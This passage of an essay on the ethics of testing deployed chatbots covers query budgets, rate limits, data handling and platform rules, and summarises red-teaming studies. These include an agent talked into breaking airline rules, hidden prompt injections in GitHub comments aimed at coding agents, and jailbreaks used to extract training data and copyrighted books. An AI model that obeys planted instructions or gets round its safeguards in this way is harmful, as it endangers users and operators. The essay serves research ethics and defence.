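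A tester may also take up a small developer's time. OpenAI advises developers to limit how much each user can send, and to consider a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds the limit. A review might take the developer an afternoon.

Traffic above a customer's limit may have no noticeable effect on a large service, because the limit defines what the customer is entitled to send and may be far below the load that would degrade the service. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's standard limits range from 4,000 to 13,000 requests a minute, depending on the customer's tier. A student on the lowest tier who sends 4,100 in a minute has broken the limit, while a customer on the highest tier may send three times as many. Anthropic will probably answer the student's extra 100 requests with an error message, which takes almost no resources.

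Spare capacity is a poor excuse for ignoring rate limits, because outsiders can't see how much an operator has. Company policies also commonly ban denial-of-service tests, which try to overwhelm a service. A tester should therefore treat the rate limit as a maximum and work out separately who shares the allowance and who pays for the queries.

Some error messages can help a tester judge whether other users are being harmed. OpenAI uses one error for a customer whose traffic has grown too fast and another for a model that is temporarily overloaded. It advises customers who get the second error to wait and try again, but a tester has good reason to stop for the day, since other people's requests are probably failing too.

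### The query budget

How many queries a test needs depends on how rare the failure is. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer with probability *p* each time, independently of its other answers. The chance that one query produces no failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* queries in a row produce none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs this number to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

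*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 queries. For small rates, 3/*p* is a good approximation. The table also gives the time at one query every ten seconds and the cost for two of Anthropic's models, again with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out. Claude Fable 5.2 costs four times as much per token as Sonnet 5.5.

| Failure rate | Queries needed | Time | Bill, Sonnet 5.5 | Bill, Fable 5.2 |
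|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 minutes | $0.20 | $0.81 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes | $2.09 | $8.37 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8.3 hours | $20.97 | $83.86 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3.5 days | $209.69 | $838.77 |

The tester doesn't know the failure rate in advance, so they have to choose the lowest rate worth detecting. One rude answer in a hundred may be tolerable from a bot that recommends films, but one dangerous answer in a thousand is probably too many from a bot that answers questions about medicine doses. Detecting a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many queries, so testers need a stronger reason to look for rarer failures.

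If 299 queries produce no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that the chatbot is safe. If a failure does appear, a tester who only wanted to know whether one was possible can stop there. With a true failure rate of 1%, stopping at the first failure reduces the average number of queries from 299 to about 95. Measuring a 1% failure rate to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 queries.

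### Who pays the bill

OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Sol as Anthropic does for Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50 per million tokens, so 2,995 queries would cost about $105. A university can afford any of these sums, but the tester pays only when they use their own API account. In a test of the travel chatbot, the travel company would pay the firm that supplies its model. In the bus example, the volunteer pays. If the chatbot is free or has a flat monthly subscription, the operator pays.

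The bill rises quickly if the bot does more than answer short questions. A customer-service bot might add 19,000 tokens of company documents to every request, which would raise the Sonnet 5.5 bill for 2,995 queries from $21 to about $135. If it also searched the web once per question, Anthropic's search fee of $10 per 1,000 searches would add $30.

Long conversations cost more still, because the application normally sends the whole history back to the model with each new message. If the bot's instructions take up 900 tokens, each question 100 and each answer 500, a conversation of 30 questions costs about $0.73 on Sonnet 5.5, 105 times as much as a single question, and 2,995 such conversations cost nearly $2,200. The developer may pay less, because Anthropic charges less for text it has recently processed and stored. But an outside tester can't see whether the developer has turned that feature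 on, and should budget for the higher figure.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that every query has the same chance of failing, that one answer does not affect the next, and that the tester recognises every failure. All three assumptions are often false for live chatbots.

The most common problem is repeating one prompt. Suppose a chatbot always fails on 1% of questions and never on the rest. A tester who sends the same question 299 times will see either 299 failures or none, and will learn about only that question. To learn about a kind of question, the tester needs to send 299 different questions drawn at random from that kind.

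In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM Research (2025) tested whether a simulated customer could talk an AI airline agent into breaking its employer's rules, for example by cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify for cancellation. They ran each of 20 airline tasks four times. With OpenAI's GPT-4o playing both sides, a customer with no special strategy succeeded in 42.5% of runs. If every run had had the same independent chance of success, at least one of the four would have succeeded on 89% of tasks, but only 60% of tasks had a success. A more sophisticated attack succeeded in 70% of runs, which would imply at least one success on 99% of tasks, but the actual figure was 85%. Some tasks were evidently much easier to attack than others, so four runs of one task revealed less than runs of four different tasks would have.

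Answers in the same conversation are also not independent, and answers in separate conversations may not be either if the platform remembers earlier ones. An operator that notices the test may tighten a filter partway through, so that later queries reach a different system from earlier ones.

Mistakes in judging the answers also change how many queries the tester needs. If the tester's method misses half of all failures, a true failure rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the tester needs 598 queries instead of 299. If the method wrongly flags one safe answer in 200, the tester can expect one or two false alarms in 299 queries, even if the chatbot never fails.

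Finally, the formula assumes random sampling, but an attacker learns from each refusal and tries something else. A chatbot that fails on fewer than 1% of ordinary questions may still fail every time against someone who has found the right wording. Other flaws take almost no queries to find. If the travel chatbot never checks who is asking, the two-account test will probably show it on the first attempt.

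### What a small test can find

Leaking conversations to advertising and analytics companies is a flaw of this second kind. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) examined the websites of 42 chat platforms, 25 of them general-purpose chatbots and the rest aimed at education, health or legal questions. They created two accounts solely for the study and ran the sessions by hand. On a typical general-purpose chatbot, they asked for the weather in a city and a dentist in one of its neighbourhoods, then repeated both questions from the second account. They kept the number of prompts low to avoid disrupting the platforms.

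Researchers found that 21 platforms sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words. A few prompts were enough to detect this because the leak is largely automatic. Tracking scripts commonly read the title of the page a visitor is on. On a news site this is a headline, but many chatbots put a summary of the conversation there.

Trying different actions mattered more than repeating prompts. In a second round on nine of the leaking platforms, Bekos and colleagues separately tested sending a prompt, opening an older conversation, deleting one, scrolling and clicking a button. Six platforms leaked when the user sent a prompt, but all nine did when the user opened an older conversation. A tester who only sent prompts, even a thousand of them, could have missed the leak on the other three.

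Sending so few prompts limited what the researchers could conclude. Accounts with a Gmail address seemed to leak more than others, but the researchers couldn't confirm this with one session per account. The conference's reviewers also raised concerns about the limited number of measurements. By the query-budget formula, if four prompts show no leak, a tester can rule out only leaks that affect more than 53% of prompts, with 95% confidence. With twenty-nine prompts, the researchers could have detected a leak that affects one in ten with the same confidence, and they would hardly have burdened ChatGPT. They could probably have sent more prompts to the largest platforms without harming anyone, although doing so by hand would have taken much longer.

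Counting only prompts also understates the traffic. On the general-purpose platforms, the browser sent an average of 540 requests per prompt, 118 of them to trackers. Ordinary use of these sites generates this traffic too, so it is no reason to avoid the test, but a tester who automates a browser should count every request it sends.

Nakash and colleagues avoided putting load on a real business by testing in a synthetic setting, with invented customers and no live booking system. They limited conversations to 30 turns, ran each of their 50 airline and retail tasks four times, and tried their attacks on a small set of tasks before the full evaluation. They gave computing use and environmental impact as their reasons for these limits, not load on an operator, though some of the models they used were commercial.

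Even so, the number of conversations would have been alarming on a live platform. The airline tests paired each of five models as attacker with each of the same five as agent, for a total of 2,000 conversations for a single method of attack. On a real airline's chatbot, each would have been an attempt to get an improper change to a booking, and many would have succeeded. The models are now outdated, and Nakash and colleagues acknowledge that simulated tasks may miss the complexity and ambiguity of real ones. A team could partly make up for these limits by searching for weaknesses in a copy of the platform, then checking the few most promising on the live one.

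### Manners from internet-wide scanning

Researchers who scan the whole internet worked out rules for unrequested traffic long before public chatbots existed. Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman set out a widely used version in 2013 when they introduced ZMap, a tool that could check every public IPv4 address from one computer in under 45 minutes. They recommended that scanners identify themselves and explain their purpose, spread out their traffic, offer a simple way to opt out and promptly honour requests to do so, and scan no more than the research requires. Good practice also includes stopping when someone complains.

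Those rules suit a scan that sends little to each of many machines. ZMap visits addresses in random order so that no single network gets a burst of traffic. A test of one chatbot sends every query to the same operator, so the tester can only spread them out over time. At one query a minute instead of six, 2,995 queries take about two days, which puts less load on a small service. But the platform is more likely to change during a slower test. In the study by Bekos and colleagues, ChatGPT and Grok removed their trackers between the first and second rounds.

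Identifying oneself is harder for testers of AI platforms than for people who scan the internet, who can put up a web page at the address their traffic comes from. If a tester writes in the prompt that the message is part of a security test, that note becomes part of the model's input and may change its answer. Testers should instead identify themselves where people will see it but the model will not, for example by registering the account under their own name with a university e-mail address. They can also tell the operator's security staff about the test in advance.

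Advance notice spoils some measurements. A test of how quickly the operator detects abuse does not work if the staff have been warned, and an operator that knows which account belongs to the testers could treat it more carefully than the others. In such cases, the tester can send the operator the account names and times afterwards, so that staff can close any investigation and remove the test from their statistics. This is a weaker safeguard than advance notice because staff may already have spent a weekend investigating, so it is suitable only for small tests.

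Researchers testing chatbots can in principle offer opt-outs, as those scanning websites do, but each opt-out has a larger effect on the study. A scan of a million websites loses almost nothing when one owner opts out, while a study of a single chatbot ends if its operator does. In a survey of many small bots, the developers who notice the traffic and object may also be the most careful ones, so the remaining bots would look worse than the full group. Researchers should still honour opt-out requests and report how many they received.

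The practice of stopping a test when someone complains carries over easily, provided that someone is there to read the complaint. An 8.3-hour test that starts at 6 p.m. will run until after 2 a.m. A script should therefore stop automatically after repeated errors or unusually slow answers, especially on a small platform whose owner may not know whom to contact.

### Spreading queries over many accounts

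Ten accounts could finish the 2,995 queries in 50 minutes instead of 8.3 hours. The total bill would stay the same, but the operator would receive ten times as much traffic during the test.

Researchers also want extra accounts for reasons other than speed. A fresh account has no history that could influence the answers. Operators may suspend an account that sends many suspicious prompts, and a team with only one account then loses the study. Sometimes researchers want to vary the account itself. Bekos and colleagues used one Gmail address and one on their own mail server to see whether the type of address made a difference. The travel team needs a second account for its booking test.

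A large group of accounts sending similar prompts looks to an operator like model extraction, the copying of a model through its answers. Copying a model takes far more answers than one account may collect, so someone attempting it has a strong reason to open many accounts. AI laboratories reported large-scale copying of their models in 2026. An operator can't tell from the traffic alone whether the accounts belong to a competitor or a doctoral student, so it may close them all.

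Most policies forbid using several accounts to get around a limit, because a cap per account means little if anyone can open another. Deepgram's *API rate limits*, which covers a speech-recognition service, prohibits spreading traffic over several projects to bypass the limits. The company also limits each additional project on a self-serve account to one audio stream at a time. DeepSeek counts all of an account's keys together, so creating more keys, the simplest workaround, doesn't raise the limit.

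Testers can ask whether the study would still need the extra accounts if there were no rate limit. The two-account booking test would still need both, but a team using ten accounts to send the same prompts only to save time should slow down or ask for a higher limit. Anthropic accepts such requests, and DeepSeek raises its limit at no extra charge if the customer's needs justify it. If testers need a fresh start between queries, a new conversation with the platform's memory switched off is often enough.

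Asking for a higher limit works less well on consumer chatbots, which may have no procedure for it. An operator could also refuse in order to avoid an embarrassing result, which is a weakness of leaving the decision to the company under test. But a refusal usually only slows a study down. At one query every ten seconds, a single account can send 8,640 queries a day, almost three times as many as it needs to detect a failure rate of 0.1%. If the platform's cap is much lower than that, the team can look for a more common failure or run the test over several weeks.

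## What data may a tester collect, keep and publish?

Even a test that sends only a few queries can return other people's information. The surest way to avoid this is to collect only data that is already public, as many researchers do. But some flaws can't be seen from outside, and a tester who looks for them may see a stranger's messages or passwords.

### Using only published data

Under the published-data norm, a tester may read whatever anyone else could read without special access. On an app store inside a chatbot, that includes the apps' names and descriptions, the code that a website sends to every visitor's browser, code in developers' public repositories, and flaws already disclosed. The tester doesn't send attacks, log in to other people's accounts or try passwords found on public pages. Laws on scraping, the automated copying of web pages, may still restrict how the tester collects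 the data.

Ethics reviewers have good reasons to like this norm. A study of public records gives no one new private information and adds little traffic, and other researchers can check its results against the same sources. In the United States, such a study also usually falls outside the federal definition of human-subjects research.

Two recent studies applied the norm to the AI supply chain, the models and software that developers take from others and build into their own products. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A security scanner had publicly flagged all of them, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. The researchers found 3,757 of the models, or 22.1%, in at least one project, and counted more than 21,000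 references in over 5,000 repositories. More than 1,200 applications running on Hugging Face also referred to flagged models.

A model's name in a program doesn't prove that the program loads the model, or that an attack would work if it did. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this, and the conference reviewers who accepted their paper noted that it offers no evidence that anyone could exploit the uses it found. To get that evidence, the researchers would have had to run untrusted code or test other people's applications. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that readers could mistake a flag for proof that a model's publisher meant harm.

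Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, instead tested suspected flaws only in copies of software on their own computers. They collected 251 disclosed flaws in software for training and running AI models, and built an AI system that looks for similar flaws in other projects. In a trial on 20 projects, the system reported 31 flaws, of which 24 were real. Most of the seven false alarms came from code that ran as predicted but didn't let anyone do anything they couldn't already do. One tool, for instance, runs whatever code its user types, but the user normally has permission to do so.

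Nguyen and colleagues know where developers use suspect models, but not whether an attack would work. Dong and colleagues know that an attack works on their own copy of the software, but not how real companies have set it up. Neither method could reveal that a travel chatbot shows customers each other's bookings, because that fault would be in the company's own system.

Starting from published data also doesn't make the results safe to publish. Dong and colleagues found more than 20 previously unknown flaws, and withheld attack code and detailed traces for those still unfixed. For a flaw in one training tool, they name the project and explain how a malicious file reaches the weak point, but hide all but the last four characters of the advisory's number. If the flaw was still unfixed, hiding the number would have protected few people.

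### Public data that its authors thought was private

People sometimes make data public by mistake, as when programmers leave passwords in public code. A tester who finds such a password should tell its owner and not try it, since logging in with someone else's password goes beyond reading public data.

Chatbot conversations raise the same problem on a larger scale. In July 2025, Fast Company reported that Google's search results included nearly 4,500 conversations with ChatGPT, some about intimate matters such as mental health. The users had created links to share their conversations and ticked a box that let search engines find them, but many had probably not understood what the box did. OpenAI soon withdrew the option. In August, Forbes reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. Those users had only pressed a button to share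 a conversation, without being warned that it would become searchable.

Read literally, the published-data norm would have allowed a researcher to download all of these conversations. According to press reports, one researcher collected almost 100,000 from ChatGPT. Removing a conversation from Google's results doesn't delete such copies, so a user who learned of the mistake could no longer undo it.

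Someone had to read a few of the conversations to discover the problem, and the resulting publicity led OpenAI to act. But a tester needs only a count and a handful of checked examples to show that private chats are appearing in search results. Researchers studying what people tell chatbots need the text itself, and should treat it as private even though it is online. They should remove names, delete conversations that users have since withdrawn, and paraphrase instead of quoting, because anyone can search for a quoted sentence and find the original.

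### Hidden instructions on GitHub

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) had to decide how to publish data that was both public and dangerous. Text posted on GitHub can include comments that the web page doesn't display. A person reading a bug report on the site won't see them, but an AI agent that receives the raw text will. Many projects now use agents to sort bug reports and review code, so an outsider can hide a prompt injection in these comments.

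The researchers gathered 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, including every public bug report and proposed change from June to September 2026. They also checked the introductory pages of the two million most popular repositories. They posted nothing and contacted no agents. After software filtered out routine markers, 4.9 million of the reports, changes and comments still contained hidden text. The researchers used two language models to narrow these to 13,141, removed 7,890 that contained only text from the projects' own templates, and reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand.

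The researchers found 2,281 items whose hidden text addressed an AI. In two-thirds of these, a project was instructing its own agents. Only 43, or about one in 3.3 million of all the items examined, were attacks on someone else's agent. The most common aim of these attacks was to steal passwords or access keys. They also found four more attacks in the introductory pages.

The manual review also protected people's reputations. The reviewers agreed with only 32 of the 1,019 attack labels that the models had given to the items under review. If the researchers had published the automatic labels, they would have falsely accused hundreds of people of attacks, from public data alone.

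Nakibly and Babo masked usernames and replaced credentials with placeholders, but they released the attacks' original text, with a warning never to give it to an agent that can take actions. They argue that developers need real attacks to test their agents. The researchers replayed the 43 attacks offline, using imitation tools that did nothing. One small model followed eight of them, and four other models followed none. A developer would need the exact wording of the attacks, not just a summary, to repeat that experiment. The attacks were already public on GitHub, where attackers could read them.

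But the release spares an attacker the hard work of finding 43 items among 142.7 million. The paper also identifies the attacks that fooled the small model. When the researchers checked on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online and intact, so agents could still read them. The paper doesn't mention any attempt to warn the affected projects. Eleven of the attacks came from one account and were in its own repositories. The other 32 involved only 21 projects, and the researchers could have written to all of them in perhaps a day.

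The masking is also incomplete. The paper lists the repository and number of almost every attack, so readers can see who submitted those still online. One row includes the name of the account behind the eleven attacks. Some of the other attackers may be well-meaning researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that a test worked. Nakibly and Babo reasonably still counted these as attacks, because real attackers can use the same services.

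On balance, releasing the attack text seems defensible, but the researchers should have warned the projects first. They could have replaced the web addresses in the attacks with dead ones, which would have left the rest of the wording intact for testing. They could also have given the list of repositories only to other researchers who asked for it.

### Accidental access to private data

When a test exposes private data, the usual rule is to prove the flaw with as little data as possible, then stop, report the flaw and delete the data. IBM (2025) states most of this rule in its safe harbour policy: "Only use exploits to the extent necessary to confirm a vulnerability's presence." A tester may not copy data out of the system, set up lasting access or use one flaw to reach other systems.

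IBM requires testers to stop as soon as they establish that a flaw exists or come across any sensitive data, including personal information, financial information and anyone's trade secrets. They must then notify IBM immediately and disclose the data to nobody else. Pasting a leaked customer list into a commercial chatbot for a summary is also disclosure, because it gives the list to another company.

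If the travel chatbot shows the team a stranger's itinerary, the team should stop at once, because it has already proved the flaw and seen sensitive data. The team can record the time, the account it used and the kinds of information that appeared, such as a name and a flight number, without copying the name or number.

IBM's policy doesn't tell testers to delete the data, which is a gap. Deleting everything immediately can also be a mistake, because the operator may need to know whose records the tester saw so it can inform those people. A sensible order is to report first, keep only the minimum data, encrypted, while the operator investigates, then delete it and confirm the deletion in writing. Testers should also check screenshots, log files and automatic backups, where copies often survive.

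### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and talk to one another. It became famous within days in early 2026, and its founder said an AI had written all its code. The security company Wiz examined it and described the results in *Hacking Moltbook*.

Its researchers began with published data. The code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained the address of its database and a key to it. Publishing the key wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the database service, Supabase, designs such keys to be public. The operator is supposed to add rules limiting what a key holder can read or change, but Moltbook hadn't. The published-data norm therefore covered reading the key but not using it to query the database.

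The first query Wiz shows returned three agents' names and secret access keys. Anyone with these keys could have taken over the agents' accounts. The researchers then mapped the whole database and found about 4.75 million exposed records, including the access keys of 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some of the conversations contained keys to the users' accounts at other companies, such as OpenAI.

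Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January 2026. The last fix came less than three hours after the first detailed report.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:06 | Wiz reports that outsiders can read agents' keys and e-mail addresses |
| 23:29 | Moltbook closes the tables of agents and their owners |
| 00:13 | Moltbook closes the tables of private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
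| 00:31 | Wiz finds that outsiders can still edit any post |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks editing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, one with 29,631 e-mail addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook closes the remaining tables |

To prove that outsiders could edit posts, Wiz's researchers replaced the text of an existing post with a note saying it was a disclosure test. Moltbook then blocked editing so quickly that they couldn't restore the original, and its team deleted the note a few hours later. Wiz says it deleted all the data it had accessed. It gives detailed figures for what was exposed but doesn't say how many records its researchers opened or copied.

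IBM's policy didn't apply to Moltbook, but under it the researchers would have had to stop after the first query, because the answer contained working keys. They would not have read private messages or changed a post.

Wiz's actions can be defended. Moltbook's first fix left the messages readable and the posts editable, and an operator that had missed such a basic setting might not have found the remaining holes on its own. Speed also mattered because other people were finding the flaw. Gizmodo reported that a hacker, Jameson O'Reilly, had discovered the exposed keys separately. Moltbook's team worked with Wiz throughout and thanked it.

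This is a better justification for checking the other tables than for how Wiz checked them. The researchers could have used two agents of their own, read only a message between them, and edited only their own post. Editing someone else's post is especially risky on a network where thousands of agents read the posts and may act on them. Once Moltbook's team was answering messages, Wiz could also have asked for permission before each further test, or told the team which settings to check. In its account, Wiz doesn't mention asking.

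Wiz also used the database to count the people behind the 1.5 million agents, and found only about 17,000. Fortune (2026) reported that this finding could reduce enthusiasm about Moltbook. The count did little harm, because it exposed no individual and corrected a misleading impression. But it wasn't necessary for fixing the flaw, and a tester who gets into a database by accident shouldn't use it for other research.

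### Text that comes out of the model

The stop rule is harder to apply to training-data extraction because the model itself produces the private or copyrighted text, and testers often want to know how much it will produce.

In the best-known early case, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that a strange, repetitive request could make ChatGPT stop answering normally and print text from its training data. OpenAI hadn't disclosed that data, so the researchers compared the output with a huge collection of web text. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens (about 38 words), which are very unlikely to occur by chance. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised. They reported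 the flaw to OpenAI before publishing and blacked out personal details in their examples.

A tester following IBM's rule would have stopped at the first stranger's phone number. That would have proved that ChatGPT could leak personal information but not how often it did, and OpenAI might have dismissed a single case as a fluke. The published-data norm arguably also covers the passages, since the test could only match text that had already been on the web, although some of the people in them may since have had the original pages taken down. The shared chatbot conversations from 2025 could resurface in this way if an AI company's software copied them while they were public. Testers who need to measure how often leaks occur can reduce the intrusion by letting a program do the matching, reading only a small sample themselves and keeping counts instead of text.

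Tests that extract copyrighted books raise fewer privacy concerns but collect more text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four models in public use in August and September 2025. They chose 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. For each book, they gave the model a few opening words and checked whether it could continue. If it could, they kept asking for more until the model refused, the book ended or they reached a fixed limit on requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak that tries random variations of the request until one works.

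Each result's score was the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in the right order and almost exactly. Passages separated by small differences were joined, and then only those with at least 100 matching words were counted, to rule out coincidences. If a model reproduces 2,000 words of a 50,000-word novel in such passages, the score is 4%.

For the first Harry Potter book, the best run with Claude scored 95.8%, after 258 attempts at the jailbreak. Gemini scored 76.8% and Grok 70.3%. GPT-4.1 needed 5,179 attempts and scored 4.0% because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank the companies' safeguards. Harry Potter was also unusual, since most experiments with copyrighted books scored 10% or less, although Claude reproduced nearly all of two such books.

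Testing only books that are out of copyright would have avoided the legal risk, but a model may memorise old books more easily because websites copy them freely. The researchers would then have learned little about newer books, which are the subject of the current lawsuits. To measure the copying, they also needed their own copies of the books. They took these from Books3, a collection of pirated books that AI developers have used for training, although with 13 titles they could have bought them instead.

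Ahmed and colleagues were more careful about what they published. They notified the four companies and waited 90 days before publishing. They gave scores for the copyrighted books, but released full comparisons of the model's output with the original only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright. Readers can see what a near-exact copy looks like without being given the text of a copyrighted book. But other researchers can't check the Harry Potter score from the published material. They would have to extract the book again, which becomes harder as companies change their safeguards and retire old models. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot by the end of November 2025. The team could instead let an independent researcher inspect the stored text under supervision before deleting it.

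## What do the platforms' own rules allow?

The researchers who extracted text of copyrighted books from GPT-4.1 had to jailbreak it first. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to bypass its safeguards, so researchers can handle their data carefully and still break the operator's rules. Operators spread these rules over several documents, and may invite a test in one that they ban in another.

### How the documents fit together

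*Terms of service* are the contract between an operator and its users. They normally require users to follow a *usage policy*, which lists what users may not do with the product. If a user breaks either, the operator can close the account or go to court. Vulnerability disclosure policies, by contrast, permit certain tests, and some include a safe harbour for testers who keep to them.

Someone who wants to test ChatGPT has at least five documents to read. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individual users and require them to follow its usage policies. OpenAI's short disclosure policy refers testers to the rules of its security bug bounty. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second bounty, for safety flaws. Businesses and programmers who use the API have a different agreement instead of the Terms of Use.

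### What the terms forbid

OpenAI forbids individual users to "circumvent any rate limits or restrictions", and its agreement with business customers contains the same words. A team that opens ten accounts just to finish a test sooner would break this rule.

The rules on harmful output are broader. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, ban "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". These bans don't appear to be new, since OpenAI's summary of the changes, *We're updating our Usage Policies*, doesn't mention them. The policy doesn't define unsolicited safety testing, which read literally could include a parent asking an AI homework tutor for a whole essay just to see whether it refuses. The policy also allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" as long as nobody uses the results to train a rival model. A researcher who measures how often a model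 refuses dangerous questions could reasonably call the work benchmarking, but OpenAI could just as reasonably call it unsolicited safety testing.

Operators also restrict automated access. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit access "through automated or non-human means", except with an API key or where the company explicitly permits it. OpenAI tells individual users not to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". A script that sent 299 questions to either company's consumer chatbot to look for a 1% failure rate would probably breach these terms. Anthropic would let the tester run the script through its API instead, but the API may lack the consumer product's filters, hidden instructions and memory. The tester could also type the 299 questions into the chatbot by hand, which is tedious but feasible.

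Some usage policies refer directly to disclosure policies. As of June 2026, the computer attacks section of Anthropic's usage policy banned bypassing security controls without authorisation. It exempted, on certain conditions, work that the system's owner had authorised or that fell within a bug bounty or disclosure policy. This exemption avoids much of the conflict between the two policies, because a tester who follows the disclosure policy doesn't break the usage policy.

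### One act, banned and invited

The conflict is clearest in the safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March. The bounty covers weaknesses that let people bypass automation controls or evade account restrictions, suspensions and bans. The trade publication DIGIT reported that it also rewards finding ways to break rate limits. A tester normally has to violate the Terms of Use to demonstrate such a weakness.

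The rules of OpenAI's security bounty authorise testing that complies with them and override any inconsistent agreement. According to SecurityWeek, the safety bounty follows the same rules with several additions. But OpenAI's Terms of Use supersede any other agreement made before or at the same time, apart from terms for specific services, so OpenAI has given both documents priority. The bounty rules would probably prevail, because they are more specific and OpenAI could hardly invite a test and then punish it. A tester whose other work depends on the account should still get written confirmation.

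OpenAI also limits the testing it invites. Testers may use only their own accounts unless OpenAI agrees otherwise, and must keep their findings confidential until it authorises publication. A prompt injection that hijacks a user's AI agent qualifies only if it works at least half the time. One that works a tenth of the time would not qualify, even though it would hijack about 100 agents if an attacker tried it once on each of 1,000 users. Tests involving tools that connect an agent to other companies' services must also comply with those companies' terms.

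The rules on jailbreaks are the most confusing. Jailbreaks are out of scope for both bounties, and OpenAI also leaves them out of its policy on cataloguing security vulnerabilities. Yet in the security bounty's rules, OpenAI promises a safe harbour for research on "model issues" that follows the policy, and asks testers to report such issues on a separate form. Someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT in good faith can therefore expect no payment but some protection, even though the usage policy bans jailbreaking. OpenAI uses "out of scope" both for types of flaw that it won't pay for and for systems that nobody may test.

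Anthropic invites jailbreaks within a bug bounty programme. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) calls external testing crucial and warns that jailbreaks could have more serious consequences as models improve. Researchers must apply to join OpenAI's private campaigns, which focus on particular dangers such as biological weapons.

### Seven developers in 2024

Researchers complained about these rules well before the current programmes existed. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that the terms of popular systems generally prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. Where a company offered a safe harbour, it usually covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to an account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved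 the right to decide alone whether a tester had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process for suspended accounts only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most. In the one case it describes, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The lost subscriptions soon added up to hundreds of dollars, and opening new accounts was difficult because the company blocked credit cards and e-mail addresses. In its terms at the time, Midjourney told users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money by doing so that "we're going to come find You and collect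 that money from You".

The paper doesn't show how common suspensions were. Longpre and colleagues withheld most details to protect the researchers' identities, and drew many of their observations from informal conversations among themselves and colleagues. They note that these conversations left out anyone the rules had deterred from doing such research, which would lead them to underestimate the problem. On the other hand, the 23 authors were researchers who wanted better access, and they acknowledge that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

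Some of the effects researchers describe are hard to count. Researchers picked milder problems to study, or tested text instead of more provocative images, because they feared losing an account they needed for other work. Many turned to Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack on their own machines. So their choice of subject depended partly on who could suspend them, not only on which systems posed the greatest risk to the public.

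### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed that every developer make two promises. One is a *legal safe harbour*, under which the developer would not sue good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure policy. It would treat their tests as authorised, waive any terms that prohibited them, and confirm the researchers' good faith if somebody else sued. The developer could not be the only judge of good faith. Researchers could still face criminal liability, because a developer can only promise not to bring its own claims.

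A legal safe harbour would protect a doctoral student from a lawsuit, but the operator could still end her study by suspending her account halfway through the experiment. Longpre and colleagues therefore also proposed a *technical safe harbour*, under which the operator would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. The operator would offer an appeal, restore accounts it had suspended wrongly, and not block research merely because the results might hurt the company.

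Operators have made more progress on the legal promise. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues found the wording ambiguous. OpenAI still promises to protect research on model issues. Users can also still appeal against a suspension, but OpenAI's terms set no deadline for an answer and don't mention independent review, which Longpre and colleagues considered the ideal.

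### The policies of 264 companies

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked at many more companies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took 264 vendors from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched each company's website, the main bug bounty platforms and a database of security contacts for any way to report a flaw. They found 168 policies and broke them down into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. They also traced earlier versions of the policies that mentioned AI, up to August 2025.

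Of the vendors studied, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel that researchers could find. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies that supply models did better: 48% mentioned AI, and only 8% lacked a channel.

The table shows how often the policies placed seven types of AI flaw in or out of scope.

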